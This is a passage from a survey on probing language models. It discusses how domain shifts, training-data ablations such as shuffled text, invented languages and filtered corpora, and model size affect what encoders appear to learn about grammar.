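Wikipedia leads by 21 points on the Wikipedia version of the test and by 8 on the other. Familiar test words therefore explain only part of its advantage, but using the Wikipedia version alone would have made that advantage look more than twice as large. Word meanings seem to depend even more on the domain. Padovani and colleagues (2026) found that decoders chose the right verb with high accuracy only when the test sentences came from the same corpus as the training text.

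A change of domain can hurt a probe's performance even when the model stays the same. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict an essay writer's proficiency in a foreign language. The 6,049 essays came from nine collections in seven languages, with levels from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). The probes used vectors from seven models, three of which process text in both directions, as BERT does. The researchers scored the probes by agreement with the official level, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

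| Predictor | Essays from familiar collections | Essays from an unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Essay, sentence and word length only | 0.446 | 0.336 |

For the first column, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tested the probes on new essays from the same nine collections used for training. For the second, they left one collection out of the training data and tested on that. The probes' lead over a simple predictor based on three measures of length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

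Their explanation is that the probes had learned to recognise the collections. In the Italian collection, 96% of the essays are at level A2 or B1, so a probe that only detects Italian can predict the level fairly well. This doesn't help with a collection it wasn't trained on. Testing on new essays from the same collections can't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works on them too.

The drop may overstate how badly probes transfer in general. Five of the nine collections are the only ones in their language, so leaving one out often meant testing on a new language as well as a new set of essays. The levels also came from different sources, including expert ratings, rankings by a crowd of judges and the level of the course a student attended. Part of speech is defined much more uniformly, so a probe for it might transfer better.

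Changing the probe's test data can change which model looks best. On familiar collections, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.712, while a bidirectional model with 0.6 billion scored 0.649. On unfamiliar collections, the smaller model led by 0.481 to 0.453. These scores are averages over the five kinds of probe, each at its best layer.

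## What removing or altering parts of the training text reveals

In a data ablation, researchers target one kind of evidence by removing or altering a chosen part of the training text and retraining the model. For example, they might remove every sentence in which a prepositional phrase follows the subject noun, as in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. By contrast, using less training text makes every kind of evidence scarcer, and switching to another domain changes vocabulary, topics and sentence length together.

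Probing a finished encoder may reveal that its vectors link the subject *keys* to the verb *are*, but not which training sentences the link came from. If a model retrained without certain sentences scores worse than one retrained without an equal number of random ones, those sentences contributed to the score. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the link from other sentences, it may be able to pass the test without the link, or the researchers may have failed to remove all the relevant sentences. Even if a model can learn the link without the removed sentences, the original model may still have used them.

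### Shuffling the words

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-base on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia after moving every word to a new position in its sentence. In milder versions, they kept groups of up to four neighbouring words together and shuffled the groups. As a baseline, they drew words at random according to their frequency, which left almost no information about which words occur together.

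The table gives average accuracy over three seeds. The first four rows come from trained probes. The last two rows used no probe, and the encoder instead chose between two forms of a hidden word.

| Test | Normal text | Groups of four shuffled | Words shuffled | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding each word's head | 87.0 | 85.6 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
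| Number of the object | 75.9 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 66.6 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 81.8 | 76.1 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Verb agreement, Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Minimal pairs | 88.1 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

Sinha and colleagues were surprised by how well encoders pretrained on shuffled text did on the probes. These encoders also did well after fine-tuning on ordinary text, where the one pretrained on fully shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the one pretrained on unshuffled text. They conclude that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together.

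The tense results are convincing evidence that an encoder can learn something useful without word order. The encoder trained on shuffled text matches the one trained on normal text and scores 19 points higher than the word-frequency encoder. A word like *yesterday* suggests the past tense wherever it appears in the sentence.

For finding heads, the high score comes mostly from the probe. Pretraining on normal text gives an advantage of only 6.9 points over pretraining on text that preserves only word frequencies, and shuffling eliminates all of it. The probe could have up to five intermediate layers and was trained on about 40,000 annotated sentences in normal order, so it could learn much of English word order from them. On verb agreement, which requires no trained probe, shuffling the pretraining text lowers accuracy from 91% to 59%.

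The normal encoder probably scored low on object number because Sinha and colleagues ran that probe only on the last layer, which in a normally trained encoder is specialised for predicting words.

### Traces of order in shuffled text

An encoder trained on normal text without any information about word positions did far worse after fine-tuning than the one trained on shuffled text with positions. When the task was to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words meant the same thing, the first scored 57.2% and the second 89.7%. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, explain this puzzling result by showing that the shuffled text still contained traces of word order.

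The most important trace of the original order in shuffled text comes from the tokenizer. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a word like *souvenir* (*so*, *uven* and *ir*) stayed together in the right order. The encoder could learn from such words that neighbouring positions are related.

Some words in short sentences also keep their original neighbours by chance when the sentences are shuffled. Only two rearrangements of *Cats chase mice* move every word, *chase mice cats* and *mice cats chase*, and each preserves one neighbouring pair. Sentence length also provides some information, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. When Ravishankar and colleagues trained small encoders on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, the position vectors showed no meaningful pattern. A pattern appeared when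 they used different word frequencies for short and long sentences.

They then trained a linear probe to decide which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for the normal encoder, 71.8% for the shuffled one and 50.2% for the one without positions. This shows that the shuffled encoder preserves positions, but not that it learned anything about English word order. Each of its input tokens already comes with a position vector, which it could pass on without having learned that English subjects usually precede their verbs. An untrained encoder with position vectors would be a useful comparison.

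Ravishankar and colleagues also found that shuffling does more damage on some tests. When finding a word's head, the shuffled encoder trailed the normal one least if the two words were adjacent and by more if they were far apart. The encoders were also fine-tuned to decide what a pronoun refers to in sentences like *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*. The shuffled encoder scored 62.9%, compared with 73.5% for the normal encoder and 63.1% for the one without positions. So fine-tuning on ordinary sentences did not make up for the missing word order here, although it had on easier tasks.

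A sentence's words may also make its order easy to guess. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), shuffling the input lowered performance on nearly all tasks, but the loss was small or absent once a pretrained model had inferred the most likely order. An encoder trained on shuffled text might learn to do something similar, though Sinha and colleagues argue that its poor results on agreement suggest it can't reconstruct the order accurately. The most likely order can also be wrong, since *The guide followed the traveler* and *The traveler followed the guide* contain the same words. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the shuffled encoders on word analogies and again found only slight differences. The paper leaves open whether such tasks can be done without word order or the shuffling failed to destroy it.

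### Changing the training task instead of the text

If a probe can score well on encoders trained on shuffled text, it may also be insensitive to what the encoder was trained to predict. The scores below are relevant to this possibility. They come from the smallest encoders that Alajrami and Aletras trained, which have four layers, and cover two of the five training tasks, predicting hidden words and predicting random numbers.

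| Test | Hidden words | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the syntax tree | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| Main phrases of the sentence | 73.1 | 75.8 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| Number of the subject | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 78.3 | 71.0 |
| Noun or verb replaced by another | 55.9 | 50.7 |
| Average after fine-tuning | 74.7 | 68.1 |

Alajrami and Aletras suggest that encoders mainly learn which words occur together, whatever the training task. This can't easily explain the last column, because predicting random numbers doesn't require an encoder to learn this. It is more likely that, as with the larger encoders, the probes learned much of these tasks themselves.

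The two probing tasks with the largest gaps require noticing that something in a sentence is unusual. This depends on knowing what is usual, which an encoder learns by predicting hidden words. The two encoders also differ more clearly after fine-tuning than they do on most of the probes.

### Pretraining on invented languages

A more radical ablation removes natural language altogether. For *Pretraining with Artificial Language* (2022), Ri and Tsuruoka pretrained small three-layer transformers on sequences of numbered tokens, with sentence lengths copied from English Wikipedia. They varied the kind of structure in these invented languages:

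- In the simplest, every token is equally likely.
- In another, token frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on.
- In a third, each sentence has a random "topic" vector c, and a token with vector v appears with a probability proportional to exp(c · v). Tokens whose vectors point in similar directions tend to occur together.
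- In the last two, tokens come in fixed pairs, such as *5a* with *5b*. A flat language scatters the pairs, as in *5a 84a 5b 84b*, while a nested one never lets them cross, as in *5a 84a 84b 5b*.

After pretraining, the researchers froze the encoder, replaced its token vectors with new ones for English words, and trained those vectors and a parser on annotated English sentences. Encoders pretrained on the languages without pairs parsed no better than a frozen encoder with random weights. Those pretrained on languages with *5a*–*5b* pairs did better, and nested pairs helped more than flat ones.

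In a related experiment on predicting the next word, the transformer pretrained on nested pairs had a perplexity of 160.6, compared with 175.7 for the one pretrained on flat pairs (lower is better). Pretraining on English, Spanish or Japanese gave better results than pretraining on any invented language, and the three differed little even though the test was in English.

To find out what the encoders had transferred, Ri and Tsuruoka gave them random sequences and trained linear probes to identify a token's neighbours from its vector. The probes identified the nearest two tokens on each side more accurately when the encoders had been trained to fill gaps in nested sequences than when they had been trained on flat ones. Ri and Tsuruoka suggest that the transfer to English comes partly from a general tendency to encode, in each token's vector, information about the tokens at particular positions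 around it.

This is close to the context-only hypothesis of Kunz and Kuhlmann. The encoders could not have learned any English grammar from numbers, yet they helped a parser more than random weights did. An encoder pretrained on nested pairs would therefore be a stricter baseline for probes than an untrained one.

Nesting may help more by keeping the two halves of a pair close together than by adding hierarchy. In the nested language, the second half of a pair often comes directly after the first, while in the flat language the two halves can be anywhere in the sentence. Testing a flat language whose pairs are equally close together would separate these explanations.

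### Removing one construction

Filtered-corpus training removes only the sentences that contain a particular construction, whereas shuffling and invented languages change every sentence. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) built 15 filters for constructions tested in BLiMP. They applied each filter to 83 million tokens of Wikipedia and cut all the filtered corpora to the same number of sentences. They then trained LSTMs and decoders on these corpora and on unfiltered text, with five seeds each, making 160 models in total.

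Accuracy on the sets of minimal pairs that the filters targeted fell by an average of 5.4 points for the LSTMs and 4.6 for the decoders. Patil and colleagues conclude that models can learn a construction from indirect evidence, meaning related sentences that don't contain it. The results for individual sets are more varied.

| Minimal pair | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| *A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear* | 82.1 | 74.2 |
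| *Tracy praises those lucky guys / guy* | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| *A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself* | 54.2 | 57.6 |
| *Only / Even Bill would ever complain* | 92.4 | 63.1 |
| *Only those doctors who Karla respects ever …* / *Those doctors who only Karla respects ever …* | 89.7 | 91.9 |

The first two rows support the conclusion. For example, a model trained on text with no prepositional phrases after subjects can still learn that verbs agree with their subjects, and that a phrase like *of lights* can follow a noun in other positions. The third row is uninformative because the model had barely learned the rule from unfiltered text, so its accuracy could not fall much. Including such sets in the average makes the filters look less harmful than they were.

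The last two rows both test whether a model knows that *ever* needs a word like *not* or *only* earlier in the sentence and in the right structural position. The filter removed every sentence in which a word like *ever* follows *only*. Accuracy on the first set collapsed, so the models had needed those sentences. Yet they still passed the second set, which should be harder because it also requires knowing which part of the sentence *only* affects. They probably had another way to choose, such as a preference for *only* at the start of a sentence, so the unchanged score reflects the test more than what the models learned.

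### A beautiful five days

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, looked for the indirect evidence. They studied phrases like *a beautiful five days*, in which *a* unusually precedes a plural noun. Their 100-million-word corpus contained 2,448 examples, about one in every 5,000 utterances. To pass an item, a decoder had to score the correct phrase above four altered versions, such as *a five beautiful days* and *beautiful five days*, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

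Decoders trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and those trained without the construction passed 47%. Models that predict each word from only the previous three scored 0% even with the full corpus, so the decoders relied on more than short word sequences.

Misra and Mahowald then also removed constructions that might have taught the decoders about phrases like *a beautiful five days*. Removing both phrases like *a few days* and sentences like *Five miles is a long way to go*, which treat a plural quantity as a single unit, made the correct phrases clearly less probable. Removing a much larger number of unrelated utterances had less effect, so the loss of text can't explain the drop. Removing phrases like *the beautiful five days* didn't matter, although they look most similar to the construction being tested. When the decoders had seen that construction itself, removing the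 related ones made much less difference.

These results are stronger evidence of indirect learning than a small drop after filtering is, because they identify sentences that help. They also show that direct examples were important, since the decoders lost a third of their success without them.

In *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues used similar decoders to study *let alone*, as in *Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid*. The phrase occurs fewer than 300 times in the same corpus. The decoders learned where it can occur, scoring 98.6% on its need for a negative word like *not*, compared with 25% for guessing. Decoders trained on the corpus with *let alone* and related expressions such as *much less* removed still followed such rules. Even decoders trained on the full corpus did not learn the phrase's meaning. After *I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red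 crate*, they did not favor a continuation in which the red crate is heavier.

Removing every occurrence of the separate words *let* and *alone* eliminated most of the decoders' knowledge of the grammar. This result is less informative than those of the other ablations, because a model can't learn how to use a word that never appears in its training text.

### Searching for the evidence that matters

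Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for helpful sentences using influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training sentence had slightly more weight. They used Patil and colleagues' corpus, filters and decoder design. For each of the 15 phenomena, they ranked the training sentences by how much each one supported the right choices on some of BLiMP's pairs. They set aside sentences caught by the filter, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained.

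Accuracy on new pairs fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop occurred for every phenomenon in all five models and ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of those examples lowered accuracy less. A small drop after filtering can therefore mean that the remaining text contains good substitutes for what was removed, as Patil and colleagues thought.

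It is less clear what the models learn from these substitutes. The new pairs came from the same templates as the pairs used for ranking, and accuracy fell most on phenomena the models had learned poorly. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in those cases, removing the sentences may only shift preferences connected with BLiMP's wording.

*Under the Influence* (2026), a review by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which Oba and colleagues added sentences with invented words to the training text. Models learned how to use a word from sentences like the test sentences but learned little from less direct examples. Sindlinger and colleagues also ask whether models trained on filtered text really generalize or just benefit from word combinations that the filtering left in. The models limited to short sequences failed on *a beautiful five days*, which is evidence against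 the simplest version of the second explanation for that phrase.

### Filters, costs and released models

Filters rely on automatic parsers or search patterns, which make mistakes. Patil and colleagues preferred to remove too much, which leaves fewer missed examples but also deletes some of the indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald checked their search pattern by hand and found that it caught 17 of 18 examples in the final sample. They also replaced 300 of the 2,448 correct phrases with an ungrammatical order to test how much a model could learn from a few hundred missed examples. The results barely changed. This test is reassuring but imperfect, because over 2,000 correct phrases still competed with the wrong ones, while missed examples in a filtered corpus have no such competition.

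Missed examples are a greater concern in the study by Dai and colleagues, who didn't check their indirect evidence by hand. A direct example that the filter missed would probably be influential, so their method would tend to select it. Some of their filters also remove a construction only when it contains words from BLiMP. The sentence *It is not positioned to compete with those products* therefore counts as indirect evidence for agreement between *those* and its noun, although it is an ordinary example of that agreement.

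Each ablation requires training a new model from scratch. Sinha and colleagues trained each encoder on 64 GPUs for up to 72 hours, or about 4,600 GPU-hours. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU-hours to train 270 decoders, which were about half the size and learned from far less text. These compute requirements help explain why most filtered-corpus studies use small models. Sindlinger and colleagues extended the method to 5.6 billion tokens, again with decoders.

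Some of the altered models that Xia and colleagues requested in 2020 are now public. Sinha and colleagues released their shuffled RoBERTa encoders, which made the reply by Ravishankar and colleagues possible, and Alajrami and Aletras released their encoders for the five training tasks. Patil and colleagues released all their filtered models, and Sindlinger and colleagues released theirs with 10 billion tokens of parsed text that others can filter. But the filtered models are all decoders or LSTMs, and these studies tested them by comparing sentence scores. They did not test whether a probe would still find a construction in an encoder trained on text without it.

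## How model size changes what is encoded

An encoder's parameter count depends mostly on its depth (the number of layers), its width (the length of its vectors) and the size of its vocabulary. Depth and width usually grow together, as they do from BERT-base to BERT-large, so their effects are hard to separate. Width also complicates measurement, because longer vectors make the probe larger too.

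### Wider vectors, larger probes

A linear probe for the 17 parts of speech in Universal Dependencies has 2,176 weights if the encoder's vectors have 128 numbers and 17,408 if they have 1,024, not counting one constant per tag. The extra weights let the probe memorise more. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier can usually reproduce arbitrary two-way labels for up to about twice as many vectors as there are numbers in each vector. If each word has its own vector, a probe can usually memorise such labels for up to about 256 words with the narrow vectors and 2,048 with the wide ones, even if neither encoder has learned any grammar.

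One remedy is to run the probe on an untrained encoder of each size. The scores below are invented.

| Encoder | Untrained | Trained | Difference | Share of errors removed by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 numbers per vector | 70 | 90 | 20 | 67% |
| 1,024 numbers per vector | 82 | 96 | 14 | 78% |

Pretraining raises the narrow encoder's score by more points, but it removes a larger share of the wide encoder's errors. The baselines don't show which comparison is right. Measuring selectivity at each width has the same problem, because selectivity is also a difference between two scores.

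Another remedy is to reduce all vectors to a common width. A fixed random matrix can turn each vector of 1,024 numbers into 128 weighted sums, so that both probes have 2,176 weights. But this may discard information from the large encoder, which, unlike the small one, wasn't trained to fit its information into 128 numbers. Keeping the 128 directions in which the vectors vary most is not clearly safer, because grammar may lie in directions with little variation. The probe could learn the reduction itself, but then the learned matrix contains the extra parameters. In edge probing, for example, the matrix that shrinks each vector to 256 numbers has 32,768 weights for the narrow encoder and 262,144 for the wide one.

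Codelength accounts for memorising more directly, because memorising takes many examples, which lengthens the code at any width. But a wide probe can overfit the first few blocks of labels and produce a long code, even if it would eventually be more accurate than the narrow one. The result then depends on how strongly the experimenter regularises the probe, and one setting may not suit both widths.

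Reporting each encoder's best layer introduces a smaller bias, which favors deeper encoders. Suppose chance shifts each layer's score by about half a point, independently of the others. Picking the highest of 24 equally good layers then inflates the score by about 1 point, compared with 0.3 points for the higher of two. Choosing the layer on one set of sentences and scoring it on another removes this bias.

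### Depth and width in 24 small BERTs

To separate depth from width, one needs encoders that combine them in different ways. Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, trained 24 BERT-style encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 layers and vectors of 128, 256, 512 or 768 numbers. They used BERT's training text and tasks for all of them. If V is the size of the vocabulary, L the number of layers and H the width, their parameter count is roughly

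V × H + 12 × L × H²

The first term is the number of parameters in the word vectors, and the second is the number in the layers. Each layer has 4H² parameters for self-attention and 8H² for the feed-forward network. Doubling the depth doubles the second term, while doubling the width quadruples it and doubles the first. The table lists six of the 24 encoders, with layer parameters calculated from the formula.

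| Layers | Width | All parameters | Parameters in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 4.4 million | 0.4 million |
| 8 | 256 | 14.4 million | 6.3 million |
| 2 | 512 | 22.8 million | 6.3 million |
| 6 | 512 | 35.4 million | 18.9 million |
| 2 | 768 | 39.2 million | 14.2 million |
| 12 | 768 | 110.1 million | 84.9 million |

Turc and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Despite having fewer parameters, the encoder with 6 layers and a width of 512 did better than the one with 2 layers and a width of 768. They conclude that pretrained encoders benefit more from depth than from width. Without pretraining, accuracy mostly followed the total number of parameters.

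The conclusion may be right, but this comparison is less fair than it looks. The deeper encoder has fewer parameters in total only because its word vectors are shorter, and its layers have a third more parameters. Turc and colleagues also saw accuracy drop sharply between the deepest encoder of one width and the shallowest of the next, but the number of parameters in the layers falls at each of those steps too, so the drops are equally ambiguous. A better test would compare the 8-layer encoder of width 256 to the 2-layer encoder of width 512, since both have 6.3 million parameters in their layers.

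Weller and colleagues later fine-tuned two of these encoders, both with 4 layers. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the average score from 76.4 to 79.0 on GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as review classification and sentence inference. Greater width therefore helps at constant depth, at least after fine-tuning. BERT-base, with 12 layers and a width of 768, scored 84.7.

Turc and colleagues also tried taking the bottom layers of a deep pretrained encoder instead of pretraining a shallow one. For the smallest encoder, this lost more than 73% of the benefit of pretraining. The second layer of a 12-layer encoder is evidently a poor substitute for the last layer of a 2-layer one, presumably because it was trained to produce input for ten more layers. Probing a deep encoder layer by layer therefore can't show what shallower encoders would have learned.

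### Comparisons across many models

The broadest probing comparison is *Holmes* (2024), in which Waldis and colleagues used more than 200 datasets to probe over 50 language models. Scores generally rose with model size. Architecture and instruction tuning (further training on following requests) also affected scores, particularly for word forms and syntax. Like other comparisons of published models, this one can't isolate the effect of size.

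*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) used FlashHolmes, a version of the Holmes benchmark that needs less computing, to test decoders with 1 to 14 billion parameters and compressed copies of them. One form of compression stores the weights less precisely, which can shrink a 3-billion-parameter model from 6.1 GB to between 2 and 4 GB. Another sets the smallest weights to zero. Compression lowered probe scores for syntax, word forms and discourse (relations between sentences).

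Compression avoids the width problem, because a compressed model's vectors are as long as the original's and the probe has the same number of weights. The lower scores must therefore come from the vectors. But compression damages a model that has already been trained, and a small model trained from scratch might use its limited capacity better.

Oota and colleagues also tested how well each model's vectors predict brain activity in nine people listening to stories. The Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters scored equally well, 0.07 above the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a scale where 1 is the estimated maximum. The 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the 3-billion one. Unlike the scores on the syntactic probes, these predictions hardly changed under most kinds of compression, so a plateau in predicting brain activity is weak evidence of a plateau in encoding grammar.

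Some probing tasks are too easy to reveal an effect of model size. Wang and colleagues trained probes for grammaticality on BLiMP and tested them on ordinary sentences and damaged copies. The probes scored a random original above a random damaged sentence 97% of the time with the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 98% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Both results are close to the maximum, so the larger model could still encode grammar better in ways this test can't detect.

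In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) asked whether linguistic ability grows more slowly with size than factual knowledge. They tested 23 decoders with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, without probes or fine-tuning. Their linguistic score combines BLiMP with tests of word meaning, inference and paraphrase, and their factual score covers questions the model must answer from memory. With each doubling in size, the linguistic score rose by about 2 points and the factual score by about 4. Size accounted for about 50% of the variation in linguistic scores and 81% of the variation in factual scores.

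Linguistic scores rise less with model size than trivia scores do, which has been taken as support for small models that look facts up elsewhere. However, this difference is partly an effect of the scales. Guessing scores about 50% on most of the linguistic tests but almost nothing on open trivia questions, so the linguistic score has much less room to rise. Differences between model families are also large. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters had a higher linguistic score (62.1) than the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion (60.6).

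Comparing models within one family reduces this problem. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) tests language models on 20 grammatical phenomena in Quebec French. Overall, accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. Of two multilingual decoders from the BLOOM family, the one with 560 million parameters averages 84.1% across the phenomena and the one with 1.7 billion averages 86.7%. The larger model does better on 14 phenomena, equally well on three and worse on three. Both score below 30% on the hardest phenomenon, consistently favouring the wrong sentence despite the threefold difference in size.

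### Encoders of different sizes trained on the same text

Weller and colleagues' Ettin suite offers a much cleaner comparison of encoders than a mixture of published models, because its six encoders all trained for about 2 trillion tokens on the same open collection. The table gives their average GLUE score and their score for finding the right long document for a query.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | GLUE | Long-document retrieval |
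|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 7 | 256 | 79.2 | 24.4 |
| 32 million | 10 | 384 | 83.5 | 28.4 |
| 68 million | 19 | 512 | 87.2 | 30.1 |
| 150 million | 22 | 768 | 88.9 | 31.8 |
| 400 million | 28 | 1,024 | 90.8 | 36.2 |
| 1 billion | 28 | 1,792 | 91.6 | 40.2 |

The encoders grow in both depth and width at every step except the last, where depth stays constant and the extra width adds 0.8 points on GLUE and 4.0 on retrieval.

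Weller and colleagues also trained the paired decoders on another 50 billion tokens, this time to fill gaps in text using attention in both directions. On sentence inference, the 400-million-parameter encoder still beat the retrained 1-billion-parameter decoder. The original training task can therefore matter more than a 2.5-fold difference in model size.

Fine-tuning also measures how well the encoder can learn a new task, so these scores don't show how size affects what a probe can recover. The largest encoder has almost 60 times as many weights to adjust as the smallest. A linear probe on the largest would have only 7 times as many weights as one on the smallest, but the comparison would still require the remedies for width. Weller and colleagues released the training data and more than 200 checkpoints, so researchers could run probes on every size and follow the differences through training.

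Latvian encoders show some effects of size on grammar. Znotins (2026), in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, trained three sizes of ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, on the same text for 100 billion tokens each. The last column gives scores for DeBERTa, an encoder with a different design, trained on the same text for the same number of tokens. All scores come from fine-tuning.

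| Task | 59 million | 136 million | 377 million | DeBERTa, 111 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Detailed grammatical tag | 93.6 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Head and type of dependency | 91.7 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 51.3 | 57.1 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| Which sense does the word have? | 67.6 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 78.9 |
| Questions about a passage | 62.8 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 69.2 |

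Tagging and parsing improve by at most 1 point between the smallest ModernBERT and the largest, while choosing a word's sense improves by 10 points. To choose a sense, the encoder compares the sentence with each of the word's dictionary definitions. The test words don't occur in the training examples, so the encoder can't succeed by memorising each word's usual sense.

The gains in tagging and parsing are small partly because there was little room for improvement. The largest encoder makes 12% fewer parsing errors than the smallest, and 31% fewer errors in choosing word senses. The gap between the two tasks is smaller when measured by errors, but still substantial.

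DeBERTa beats the largest ModernBERT on every task in the table except answering questions about a passage, despite having less than a third as many parameters. DeBERTa is trained to detect replaced words and also handles word positions differently, so the table can't show which difference helps. These differences also mean that comparing the two models alone can't show that size harms grammar.

### When text grows along with size

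Einarsson's Icelandic encoders cover a wider range of sizes, from 12 million to 1 billion parameters, but the larger models were also trained on more tokens, with 80 tokens per parameter in the main series. The following scores come from fine-tuning. Chance is 0 on the sentence-judgment task, where 100 is perfect, and 50 on the ambiguous-reference task.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Phrase structure | Head and type of dependency | Is the sentence grammatical? | Ambiguous references |
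|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1.0 billion | 86.4 | 73.8 | 43.2 | 50.8 |
| 25 million | 2.0 billion | 88.0 | 75.9 | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| 59 million | 4.8 billion | 89.3 | 77.0 | 63.2 | 49.7 |
| 136 million | 10.9 billion | 90.1 | 78.1 | 67.5 | 50.1 |
| 378 million | 30.2 billion | 90.2 | 79.0 | 73.4 | 48.9 |
| 1 billion | 80.0 billion | 91.0 | 79.8 | 78.6 | 59.2 |

As in Latvian, parsing improves slowly with model size, while judging whether a sentence is grammatical keeps improving up to the largest encoder. Part-of-speech accuracy rises only from 95.6% with the smallest encoder to 98.0% with the largest, but the largest makes fewer than half as many errors. Only the largest encoder resolves ambiguous references clearly better than guessing, much as the MiniBERTas improved on ambiguous pronouns only with the largest amounts of training text.

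Einarsson trained a second series with 160 tokens per parameter, so the effects of model size and amount of training text can be roughly separated for the smallest encoders. In that series, the encoder with 12 million parameters processed about 2 billion tokens, almost exactly as many as the encoder with 25 million parameters did in the first series.

| Task | 12 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 12 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 25 million parameters, 2 billion tokens |
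|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.6 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Phrase structure | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Head and type of dependency | 73.8 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 43.2 | 46.4 | 51.2 |

Doubling the text adds 3.2 of the 8 points gained in judging sentences, and doubling the model size adds the other 4.8. For dependencies, doubling the text adds 0.3 points and doubling the size adds 1.8. At this scale, size seems to contribute more than text on all four tasks, though the split for judging sentences is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of about 5 points.

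At the top of the range, larger encoders saw little new text. The whole collection has about 9 billion tokens, and the encoder with 136 million parameters went through it slightly more than once, while the largest went through it almost nine times. The largest encoder's higher scores must come from its size, the repetition or both, and the main series can't separate these.

Einarsson trained most of the larger encoders only once. A second run of the 378-million-parameter encoder, with the same recipe and seed, scored 3.1 points higher at judging sentences. The 35-point rise across the series is much larger than this variation, but the 5.2-point difference between the two largest encoders is less certain.

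Another experiment suggests that size affects where an encoder stores what it has learned. Einarsson started some Icelandic encoders from the weights of the English Ettin encoder of the same shape. In one version, the Icelandic word vectors started from English ones. In a second, they started from random numbers, so only the layers came from the English encoder.

When Icelandic text was scarce, both the full pretrained encoder and the version with random word vectors answered questions about a passage better than a model trained from scratch. The layers alone provided 50% of the full benefit in the smallest encoder, 74% in the next and 93% in the one with 59 million parameters. Larger encoders therefore seem to keep less of their useful information in the word vectors and more in layers that also work for another language. These percentages are ratios of noisy differences, and the version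 with random word vectors had only one pretraining run at each size.
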